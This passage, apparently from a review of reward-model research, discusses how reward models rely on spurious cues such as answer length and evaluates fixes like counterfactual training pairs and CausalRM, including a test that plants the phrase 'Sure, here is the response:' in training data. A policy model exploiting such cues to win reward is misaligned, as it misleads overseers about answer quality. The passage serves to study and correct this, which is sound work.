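Accuracy and sensitivity conflicted even more when Moya and colleagues continued training the old model on the pairs and ties instead of starting over. On the hotel task, accuracy with an unrelated cue rose from 73.4% to 86.9%, but sensitivity also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. The emoji task showed the same pattern. This resembles the behavior of the networks that kept using a planted box after fine-tuning. But sensitivity is a squared margin, so it also grows when a model becomes more confident about everything. Doubling all of the model's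 scores would quadruple its sensitivity without changing any ranking. Comparing the margin on ties with the margin on ordinary pairs would show whether the model depended on the cue as much as before.

In a single run, the larger Qwen3-4B model depended more on the hotel details at the start (12.7% accuracy with the cue reversed), and using all 2,000 ties raised its accuracy only to about 82%. The method also needs a known cue and an edit that changes only that cue, which is much harder to make for length than for blue diamonds.

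### Changing the representation instead of the data

Yang and colleagues propose CausalRM, which splits the reward model's internal description of an answer into two parts and computes the score from only the first. As in task scrubbing for robots, a reversed training signal removes from the second part whatever predicts the preferred answer. The two parts together must still be enough to reconstruct the original description, and a further penalty limits how much information each can hold. The method needs neither edits nor a list of cues.

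It isn't obvious why this should remove a spurious cue. If raters usually prefer longer answers, length predicts preference just as a core feature does. The reversed signal should then remove length from the second part, and reconstruction would push it into the first, where it affects the score. Only the limit on information discourages the first part from encoding length, and that limit applies to length and accuracy alike.

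CausalRM's results are nevertheless good, and they include tests of policies trained with it. The policy trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 72.5% using the best earlier reward model and 67.8% using the standard one. The policy's predicted reward and true accuracy rose together throughout training. In open-ended dialogue, another language model judged its answers better than the standard policy's in 54.8% of cases and worse in 12.1%. These figures can't be compared directly with Crome's because the training data and base models differ.

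CausalRM's average score hardly changed with solution length, while the other reward models' scores varied considerably. This comparison is weaker evidence than a counterfactual pair would give, because long and short solutions in a dataset also differ in other ways.

A better test is to plant a cue in the training data. Yang and colleagues added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training pairs, and to 30% of both in the test pairs. Accuracy was lower than after training on unaltered pairs, by 11.4 points for the standard reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. The test is fairly easy, because only 42% of the test pairs have the phrase on just one answer, and that answer is the better one as often as the worse one. Putting the phrase mainly on the rejected test answers would show how much the models still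 depend on it.
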